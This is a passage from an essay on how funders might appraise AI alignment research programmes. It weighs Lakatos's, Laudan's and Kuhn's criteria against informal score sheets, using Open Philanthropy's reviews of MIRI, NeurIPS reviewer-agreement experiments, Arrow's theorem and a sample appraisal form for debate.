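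Other programmes have recovered from worse positions. In the 1970s most string theorists left the field, because a different theory explained the force that string theory was meant to explain. Only a few people kept working on it until new results in the 1980s made it popular again, though it still lacks a confirmed prediction. The networks that Doerig and colleagues defend had a similar low point, when earlier brain-inspired vision models could not recognise objects in ordinary photographs. Later networks, trained on large collections of photographs, could, and their internal activity resembled activity in the visual system.

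### Feyerabend's dilemma

Feyerabend based his objection to Lakatos on recoveries like these. If scientists must leave a degenerating programme and funders must stop paying for it, they will end some programmes that would have recovered. Lakatos will then have ruled out some of the best science, which is what he accused Popper of doing. If scientists may stay as long as they like, Lakatos's test can label a programme degenerating but forbids nothing, and Feyerabend thought it hardly differed from his own slogan, "anything goes".

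Lakatos replied that his test could be used to appraise how a programme was doing, but not to advise scientists or funders on what to do next. His only condition for staying with a degenerating programme was that people publicly admit its failures, including the predictions that failed and the lack of new ones.

Lakatos died in 1974 without giving a fuller answer. In his surviving letters to Feyerabend he threatens to demolish him but gives no argument that would do so. The encyclopedia still calls the dilemma an open problem. The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested reading Lakatos's rule as advice to historians on how to describe a science in retrospect. Read that way, the rule survives, but it is useless to a funder, who has to decide before the outcome is known.

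A funder can avoid part of the dilemma because she doesn't have to decide whether a programme is dead. Her grants end on a fixed date, so the test needs no time limit of its own. She only has to decide whether the next two or three years of work are worth more in this programme than in another. She can also reduce a programme's funding without ending it. String theory survived its worst decade with a handful of researchers and little money. A small grant preserves most of a declining programme's chance of recovery at a fraction of the cost of full funding.

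The most useful part of Lakatos's reply is his demand that programmes keep an honest public record of their successes and failures. This takes little work and doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did it when they announced that the main theorem of their earlier preprint on debate was wrong. Each programme could easily go further and publish a yearly list of what its members expected to prove or observe, what they found, and which assumptions they added.

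### Do scientists judge theories this way?

Lakatos, Laudan and Kuhn all claimed support from the history of science, mostly from cases they had chosen themselves. In the 1980s Larry Laudan helped to organise a more systematic check, and he published the results with Arthur Donovan and Rachel Laudan in 1988 as *Scrutinizing Science*. They restated the theorists' claims in a shared vocabulary, replacing "paradigm", "research programme" and "research tradition" with "guiding assumptions", and asked specialists to compare individual claims with episodes they knew well, from Galileo's astronomy to plate tectonics.

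Several of the studies contradicted Lakatos, because the scientists involved had not given novel predictions the special weight that he did. Henk Zandvoort's chapter on nuclear magnetic resonance, the effect behind MRI scanners, found that usefulness to other sciences, such as chemistry, mattered a great deal. This is a reason to ask whether anyone outside an alignment programme has found a use for its results.

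The exercise had its own weaknesses. One author usually judged each episode, so the book can't show that a second historian would have reached the same conclusion. Evidence that scientists ignored novelty also doesn't show that they were right to, so it can't refute a test meant to improve on their habits.

Two philosophers have since looked for Kuhn's virtues in present-day science. Samuel Schindler surveyed natural scientists, social scientists and philosophers on how much each virtue matters to them. Moti Mizrahi searched large collections of scientific texts for explicit mentions of virtues such as simplicity and consistency. He found them in fewer than 30% of the cases where scientists discussed models, fewer than 20% for theories and fewer than 15% for hypotheses.

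Neither method shows how scientists choose. A biologist may prefer the simpler of two models without writing the word "simple", so Mizrahi's low figures don't prove that scientists are indifferent to simplicity. Questionnaires let people endorse simplicity and accuracy in general without saying which they would sacrifice when the two conflict. Kuhn expected scientists to share a list of criteria but disagree about how to apply it, so agreement on the list would not count against him, and it would not help a funder much.

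### Criteria made for physics

Some alignment researchers reject the whole approach. They complain that the classic philosophers of science looked for a few universal rules and took physics as the model for all research. But physicists may have succeeded partly because their problems are unusually easy to handle. A physicist guessing an unknown function, for example, can assume that it is simple and smooth, and she is usually right. Nobody should expect that to work for the behaviour of a large neural network or a society. On this view, researchers should find out which strategies work in which circumstances and choose the ones that suit alignment.

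Physicists make a similar complaint. Leonard Susskind, one of the founders of string theory, mocked its critics as "Popperazzi" and argued that scientists create good method as they go along. But Johansson and Matsubara point out that he never denied that string theory must eventually be tested, only that its critics could know it never would be. So even physicists who reject the philosophers' rules often still hold that a theory must eventually face a test.

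The tests also don't all come from physics, since Lakatos first used the idea of degeneration against Carnap's inductive logic. But this is a fairly weak reply, because a test can have mixed origins and still work only in physics.

To decide whether a criterion applies to alignment, we can ask why it counts as evidence and whether that reason holds there. Novel predictions count for more than known facts because a theorist can adjust a theory to fit what she already knows. This reason probably applies even more strongly to debate protocols than to theories of gravity, since protocols are easier to adjust. The criterion should therefore carry over to alignment, though an advocate's list of novel facts still needs checking.

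Simplicity is a much less secure criterion. In physics, simple laws have often turned out to be true. We have no comparable record for trained networks or human values, so a simple model of what people want may be simple because it leaves out most of what they want. Duerr and Wolf's test for ad hoc theories is somewhere in between. They can fault MOND for fitting badly with accepted physics because the body of accepted physics is large. Alignment has less established knowledge for a theory to conflict with, but a formalism can still fail such a test if it conflicts with what experimenters know about how models generalise, as Krakovna and Kramár's does.

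The objection applies most strongly to how much patience cases such as Copernicus's seem to recommend. For the astronomers who kept working on his system, the only harm in waiting was that the answer came later. A reviewer who judges reasonable delay by that example will be far too lenient with a programme whose results people may need within a few years.

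## Informal scoring, and how it compares

Hardly any funders of alignment research use Lakatos, Laudan or Kuhn to judge it. Most ask people they trust for an overall impression, or have experts rate research areas against a few criteria. Some of these ratings are public, so we can compare them with later results.

### How Open Philanthropy judged MIRI

The most detailed public record comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In 2016 it was considering giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, and MIRI sent it five recent results to assess. According to Open Philanthropy, two of its four technical advisers reviewed each of the four results MIRI had written up, and seven computer science professors and one graduate student wrote outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about a hundred hours trying to understand how the research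 was supposed to make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that agent foundations had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might support. Its advisers compared MIRI's total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because so few people were qualified to assess the work and partly to recognise MIRI's early writing on the alignment problem.

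Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the individual reviews of three papers. Two outside reviewers read a paper on learning to predict outcomes that arrive after long delays. One thought a postdoctoral researcher with the right background could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and would need a month or two to write up a correct proof. The other thought any competent graduate student could do it in a day or two. One listed nine earlier works on delayed feedback, while the other said the set-up was too new to draw on earlier work. Yet both thought the paper did little to clarify its subject.

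The best-received paper showed how a theorem prover can reason about a version of itself. Its outside reviewer guessed that only about twenty people in the world had the background to start such a project straight away. Two advisers doubted that practical AI systems would ever face the problem it addressed. One, who considered most safety research speculative, still rated the paper "fairly typical" of the field, and the other rated it "less promising than usual". Their verdicts differed although their reasons were much the same, whereas the delay paper's two reviewers had agreed on a verdict for different reasons.

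Open Philanthropy also asked the outside reviewers how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results. Yudkowsky had warned that difficulty is a poor guide, because he expected the simple core of a solution to look obvious once found. His example was utility indifference. He said Armstrong's first version failed but turned a joke about the dangers of holding an off switch into a problem that people could work on. Knowing the difficulty still helps a funder, because someone else will probably produce an easy and interesting result without her money.

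### A forecast of the reviews

Before the reviews came in, Open Philanthropy asked Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, to predict them. For each paper, he gave the probabilities that outside reviewers would find it good, middling or bad, and he published the figures afterwards (Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*).

| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | A fair reading of the outside reviews |
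|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | 25% | 65% | 10% | Good |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Middling |
| Delayed outcomes | 35% | 57% | 8% | Bad |

A standard way to score such a forecast is to add up the squared differences between each probability and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the others). A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 2. Soares scores 1.30, 0.24 and 0.75, an average of 0.76. Someone with no opinion, who gave each of the three outcomes equal probability, would have scored 0.67. Soares also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one reviewer found several gaps in the main proof of the paper on delays. Soares agreed that the proof was lax, and a colleague posted clarifications.

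Three forecasts are far too few to show whether he is a good judge of reviewers, and another reader might classify the reviews differently. But anyone can check his forecasts, because he gave numbers before he knew the answers.

MIRI also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they wouldn't have time to absorb the context. If that was right, poor reviews were weak evidence of poor progress. But any research group could say the same about a bad review, and Open Philanthropy saw no better way to answer the question.

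### From two weak papers to a large grant

An adviser placed "Inductive Coherence" between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual", and the adviser who reviewed the paper on delays chose between the same two labels. Soares agreed that neither paper was compelling alone. One gave a way to respect logical relations between claims, and the other a way to learn from observed patterns. The simple versions of the two methods were incompatible, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction.

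Reviewers who marked the papers one at a time had little chance of seeing this. Lakatos judged a series of theories, so his test would at least have made them ask what the two papers were leading to. However, the five results in the review also included logical induction, presented in an unpublished talk to Dewey and Paul Christiano, and the overall verdict was still unfavourable.

In 2017 Dewey published an assessment of the agenda. He thought there was about a 20% chance that mature work of this kind would significantly help researchers build aligned AI if they did little other safety research, and about 10% if they did a reasonable amount. He said his estimate would be most likely to rise if he saw a case where a complete, axiomatic description of an AI system had helped someone fix or design a real one. He still wanted some of the work to continue, because few other funders would pay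 for it.

He also counted the lack of enthusiasm among AI researchers as evidence against the agenda. But he thought highly of MIRI's decision theory, even though few philosophers advocated it, because a few he knew had evaluated it seriously. He had found nobody who could similarly vouch for the rest of the work.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) noted that the funder now had a higher opinion of MIRI's technical output. But Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research on balance, given its advisers' views, and said it would not usually make such a grant to any lab on the strength of one review.

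*Could we re-open this discussion in view of MIRI's achievements*, an online forum post, complained that the funder had given a few lines of explanation for a grant more than seven times the size of the last one, and had relied on an anonymous reviewer of a paper that no journal had published. The size comparison is a little unfair, since the new grant covered three years. The complaint about the explanation is better founded, because the funder didn't publish the review, so outsiders can't tell which of the reviewer's arguments persuaded it.

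### Rating whole research areas

Other ratings cover many areas at once. The usual sheet has columns for importance, tractability and neglectedness, and comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money. In its strict form, the three are quantities that multiply:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}} \times \frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ more resources}} \times \frac{\%\text{ more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}.$$

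The middle units cancel, leaving the quantity the funder wants to know. But hardly anyone can measure these quantities for a line of mathematical research, so raters score each one out of five.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) rated 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security on two of these criteria, importance and tractability. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 replied. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. Respondents scored each statement from 1 to 5, and the survey team multiplied the two average scores to get a figure for "promise".

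Research on how abilities emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.25. Evaluations of whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons came second at 20.22, followed by evaluations of deception and similar behaviour at 20.19. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and each gave it 5. If one of them had given it 4, the area would have dropped to third. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results only as a rough guide.

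The definitions put formal research at a disadvantage. As O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, work that might matter a great deal but can't deliver within two years will score badly. Eight areas scored as highly important but not tractable on this scale, including eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows.

Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues see this as a strong signal for funders. But they had mostly invited people who wrote the main papers in each area, and respondents chose which categories to rate. Researchers who considered their own subject hopeless would probably have stopped working on it.

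Different criteria can also produce different lists. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* ranked priorities for protecting AI systems from attack. Shared resources, such as protocols for assessing security, were the most cost-effective, while the most important priorities tended to need government action, large partnerships or deep technical research.

Some people estimate how much of alignment is finished. In 2026 one researcher guessed 10–20%, after comparing the work so far with other large efforts and reviewing recent progress. By this researcher's figures, people have spent between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years on AI safety, with a middle value of about 10,000. Making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and the moon landings, including earlier work on rockets, took about 3.5 million. If alignment is as hard as steam engine safety, it may be between a third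 and two thirds done. If it is as hard as the moon landings, it is about 0.3% done. The 10–20% guess is in effect a choice of a point between these two, and a funder can't learn from it which formalism contributed to the progress.

### How often raters agree

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who were running the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, had two separate committees review the same 170 papers. The committees reached different decisions on 26% of them. *The NIPS experiment*, a blog post about the results, points out that this figure understates the problem. The conference accepted only about 22% of papers, so a second committee would have rejected between half and two thirds of the papers that the first accepted. The reviewers did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. Committees that chose at random would have disagreed on 34% of papers, and each would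 have rejected 78% of the papers the other accepted.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence estimated that half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. For accepted papers, they found no correlation between the scores and citation counts seven years later. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

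NeurIPS (2021) repeated the experiment with a tenth of its submissions, because the conference had grown more than fivefold. The committees disagreed on 23% of papers, and a second run would have changed about half the list of accepted papers. The organisers' analysis also suggested that accepting fewer papers would make the choice more arbitrary, which is a concern for a funder who can afford only one proposal in ten.

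Agreement was worse in a 2018 study by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues, in which 43 reviewers assessed 25 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Two ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of two different ones. But the institutes had eventually funded all 25, so there was little difference in quality to detect. Elena Erosheva and colleagues showed in 2021 that agreement can fall almost to zero when researchers look only at the strongest proposals, even if the same reviewers agree fairly well across all the proposals.

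More raters would make the scores more reliable. If half the variation in each person's scores reflects a judgement that all the raters share, and the rest is independent, the shared judgement accounts for $k/(k+1)$ of the variation in the average of $k$ raters, which is 75% for three raters and 90% for nine. By this rough measure, the scores for the survey's top areas, which had between three and nine ratings each, are only moderately reliable. Averaging can't remove an error that every rater shares, such as a preference for whatever kind of work is easiest to publish this year.

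### Why adding up criteria is unsafe

Raters who agree on every mark can still rank programmes differently if they combine the marks differently. Suppose a funder gives agent foundations 5 for importance, 1 for tractability and 3 for neglectedness, and gives assistance games 3, 3 and 2. Agent foundations leads by 9 to 8 if she adds the marks, but assistance games lead by 18 to 15 if she multiplies them, because a very low mark reduces a product more than a sum.

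Whether to add or multiply the marks depends on what they mean. Adding is right if each extra point stands for the same multiple, say ten times as important, because the marks then behave like logarithms. Multiplying is right if a mark of 4 means twice as much as a mark of 2. Most sheets leave this undefined, and a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" supports neither reading. When marks are multiplied, the numbering of the scale can also change the ranking. On a scale from 1 to 5, an area with marks of 5 and 1 beats an area with two marks of 2, since 5 is more than 4. If the same five answers are numbered from 0 to 4, the products become 0 and 1, and the other area wins.

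She could rank the formalisms on each criterion instead of giving them marks, but majority rule might then produce no winner. Suppose she ranks them X, Y, Z for accuracy; Y, Z, X for scope; and Z, X, Y for simplicity. X then beats Y on two of the three criteria, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two.

Giving points for each place avoids the circle but causes another problem. Suppose three proposals are judged on Kuhn's five criteria, and they rank X, Y, Z on accuracy, consistency and scope but Y, Z, X on simplicity and fruitfulness. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, Y wins with 7 points to X's 6 and Z's 2. Without Z, which is worse than Y on every criterion, X beats Y on three criteria to two. The funder's choice between X and Y therefore depends on whether somebody also submitted Z.

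The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that rules of this kind can't avoid all such trouble. He was studying how to combine voters' preferences. In 2011 the philosopher Samir Okasha applied the theorem to Kuhn, with the criteria as voters and the theories as candidates. It concerns four conditions on a rule for combining rankings:

- The rule yields a consistent overall ranking, whatever the rankings on the separate criteria.
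- If every criterion puts X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each criterion ranks those two.
- No single criterion always decides the outcome.

With at least three theories and two or more criteria, no rule satisfies all four conditions. Majority rule violates the first, and awarding points by rank violates the third. Kuhn had said that scientists share no single procedure for choosing between theories, and Okasha's argument implies that no acceptable procedure exists if all four conditions must hold.

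Okasha's own way out, which he took from the economist Amartya Sen, is to use more information than rankings. Statisticians do this when they compare models of the same data. The Akaike information criterion gives each model the score

$$2k - 2\ln L,$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters and $L$ is the probability that the best-fitting version gives to the data. Lower scores are better, so an extra parameter is worth having only if it raises $\ln L$ by more than 1. The exchange rate between simplicity and fit comes from a mathematical argument about how well the model will predict new data. Nobody has a similar argument about how much usefulness an agent should give up in order to accept shutdown more reliably. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga doubts that Okasha's way out works for choosing between theories in general.

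Michael Morreau argued against the first condition on the grounds that a theory's simplicity doesn't vary, so a rule for choosing between theories needn't handle every imaginable simplicity ranking. If enough criteria are fixed in this way, the theorem no longer applies. This reply has limits, because economists have proved related results for a single fixed set of rankings, using stronger conditions in place of Arrow's. It also fits alignment poorly, because although the simplicity of a definition may be fixed, fruitfulness and tractability change as people prove theorems and run experiments.

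Wulf Gaertner and Nicolas Wüthrich proposed that scientists grade theories on every criterion in one shared vocabulary, such as "good" or "poor", and give each grade a number of points. The totals always give a consistent ranking and satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades. This is close to what a funder does with marks out of five. She still faces the choice between 9 against 8 and 15 against 18, because someone has to decide how many points each grade is worth and whether "poor" on one criterion is as bad as "poor" on another.

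So a score sheet still has Kuhn's problem, because the weights are still there, implicit in the arithmetic. As with Laudan's weights, the funder can at least check whether the ranking changes when she multiplies the scores instead of adding them.

### The four cases side by side

The table below compares the philosophers' methods with informal scoring for importance, tractability and neglectedness. The scores are plausible guesses, and all the verdicts are reconstructions. Only the verdicts from applying Lakatos's test to debate and agent foundations, Laudan's to shutdown, and Kuhn's to assistance games rest on a full appraisal.

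| Case | Lakatos | Laudan | Kuhn | Score sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Progressive in theory; later versions untested | Solves problems steadily, but each repair adds an assumption | Fruitful, also for outsiders; mixed accuracy | 4, 4, 2: sum 10, product 32 |
| Agent foundations | Progressive for the theory of belief; no benefit to safety yet | One old problem solved; poor fit with how AI systems now work | Wide scope; accuracy unknown | 5, 1, 3: sum 9, product 15 |
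| Shutdown problem | Repairs cover more requirements; little testing | Accept nothing; pursue incomplete preferences, by a small margin | Many proposals, no shared formalism | 4, 3, 3: sum 10, product 36 |
| Assistance games | Deference fails under realistic assumptions; helpfulness holds up in one game | Explains teaching, but creates a problem about concealment | Pursue, don't accept | 3, 3, 2: sum 8, product 18 |

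Debate and the shutdown problem score highest on the sheet whether the funder adds or multiplies, but the order within the top two and within the bottom two depends on which she does. The sheet is more helpful for choosing which two to back, because none of the philosophers' tests gives a reason to drop any of the four. If she has already decided to back debate, she can learn from Lakatos's column, but not from debate's score of 32, that she should pay for an experiment on its newest version.

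A score sheet is the most definite of the methods because it always produces a number. That number looks more precise than it is, since a small change in one mark can change the ranking. Lakatos's test gives a qualified verdict, and Laudan's gives a verdict only after the reviewer has chosen weights. Kuhn didn't think his criteria should produce a single answer.

We know more about how much reviewers agree when they rate informally than when they use any of the philosophers' methods. Agreement on informal ratings is better than chance but much worse than a funder would like. For the philosophers' tests, the only evidence comes from disputes in physics, in which capable people reached opposite verdicts, and nobody has measured agreement on an alignment programme. A more elaborate method won't necessarily bring more agreement, and may only give two reviewers more points on which to differ.

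A funder could test which method produces more agreement by giving the same summaries of a dozen programmes to four panels. Two panels would fill in a score sheet, the other two would answer the philosophers' questions, and the funder would compare how often each pair agrees. A dozen programmes would give only a rough answer, compared with the 170 papers NeurIPS used in its own test of reviewer agreement, but the result would be the first evidence of its kind.

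The sheet is worst at giving lasting verdicts, because neglectedness changes when other people spend money. Before Resolution received its $160 million in 2026, a reviewer might reasonably have given agent foundations 5 for neglectedness instead of 3. Its sum would have been 11, the highest of the four. The grant would have moved it from first place to third without any change in the research. That drop is right for deciding where the next dollar should go, but it doesn't measure progress. Verdicts from Lakatos's test should change only when researchers produce a new result or the reviewer changes her mind about the hard core. Open Philanthropy's change of view in 2017 did follow a new result, though the opinion of just one reader was decisive.

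Reviewers who use the philosophers' methods are more open about what would overturn a verdict, though this comes more from habit than from logic. Lakatos's test makes a reviewer write down a prediction, so it is easy to add what happens if the prediction fails. A mark of 4 for tractability comes with no such statement. But Dewey gave percentages, his reasons for them and the evidence that would raise the percentages without using any philosopher's method, and on this point his assessment was as good as any verdict in the table.

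### An appraisal form

A short form can combine the philosophers' questions with Soares's practice of forecasting before the answer is known. A reviewer has filled in the form below for the debate research programme.

| Question | Answer for debate, 7 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| What decision is this for? | A two-year research grant, so pursuit and not acceptance |
| What will the researchers not give up? | Two opposed AIs, and a human who judges small points |
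| What trouble led to the latest protocol, and what does it predict? | Liars could hide flaws in long arguments; under the prover-estimator rules, hiding a flaw should earn them little |
| Has anyone tested that? | No, though nothing prevents it |
| Which problems has the work solved? | The honest side no longer needs impossible amounts of computing |
| Which problems has it created? | The argument must be stable, and nobody has shown that training reaches the right strategies |
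| What have outsiders done with it? | Run experiments with human and AI judges; proved rival results |
| Where is the strongest rival better? | One prover is enough when small errors in human answers don't change the result |
| Why might a competent reviewer disagree? | She may think that hidden flaws refuted the original idea in 2020 |
| Verdict | Fund it, with the untested prediction as the first task |
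| Forecast | 65% that liars do clearly worse under the new rules than under ordinary recursive debate, if someone runs the test on suitable questions |
| What would overturn the verdict? | Liars keep winning in that test, or two more years bring new theorems and no test |
| Next review | October 2028, or when the experiment reports |

The 65% is one reviewer's guess, given so that others can score her accuracy later, as they can score Soares's. After twenty or thirty such forecasts, a funder would begin to know whose guesses to trust, something they could not learn by rereading the reviews.

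The form works best if two people fill it in separately before they talk. If they agree on every line but reach different verdicts, they are weighting the lines differently, and the funder can settle that by deciding what she wants. If they disagree about what the researchers will not give up, they are appraising different programmes and should ask the researchers. Disagreement about whether someone has tested a prediction is the easiest to resolve, because one of them has missed a paper.

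The line about why a competent reviewer might disagree is the one people will be most tempted to leave blank, so a supporter of a rival programme should fill it in, as with the list of anomalies.
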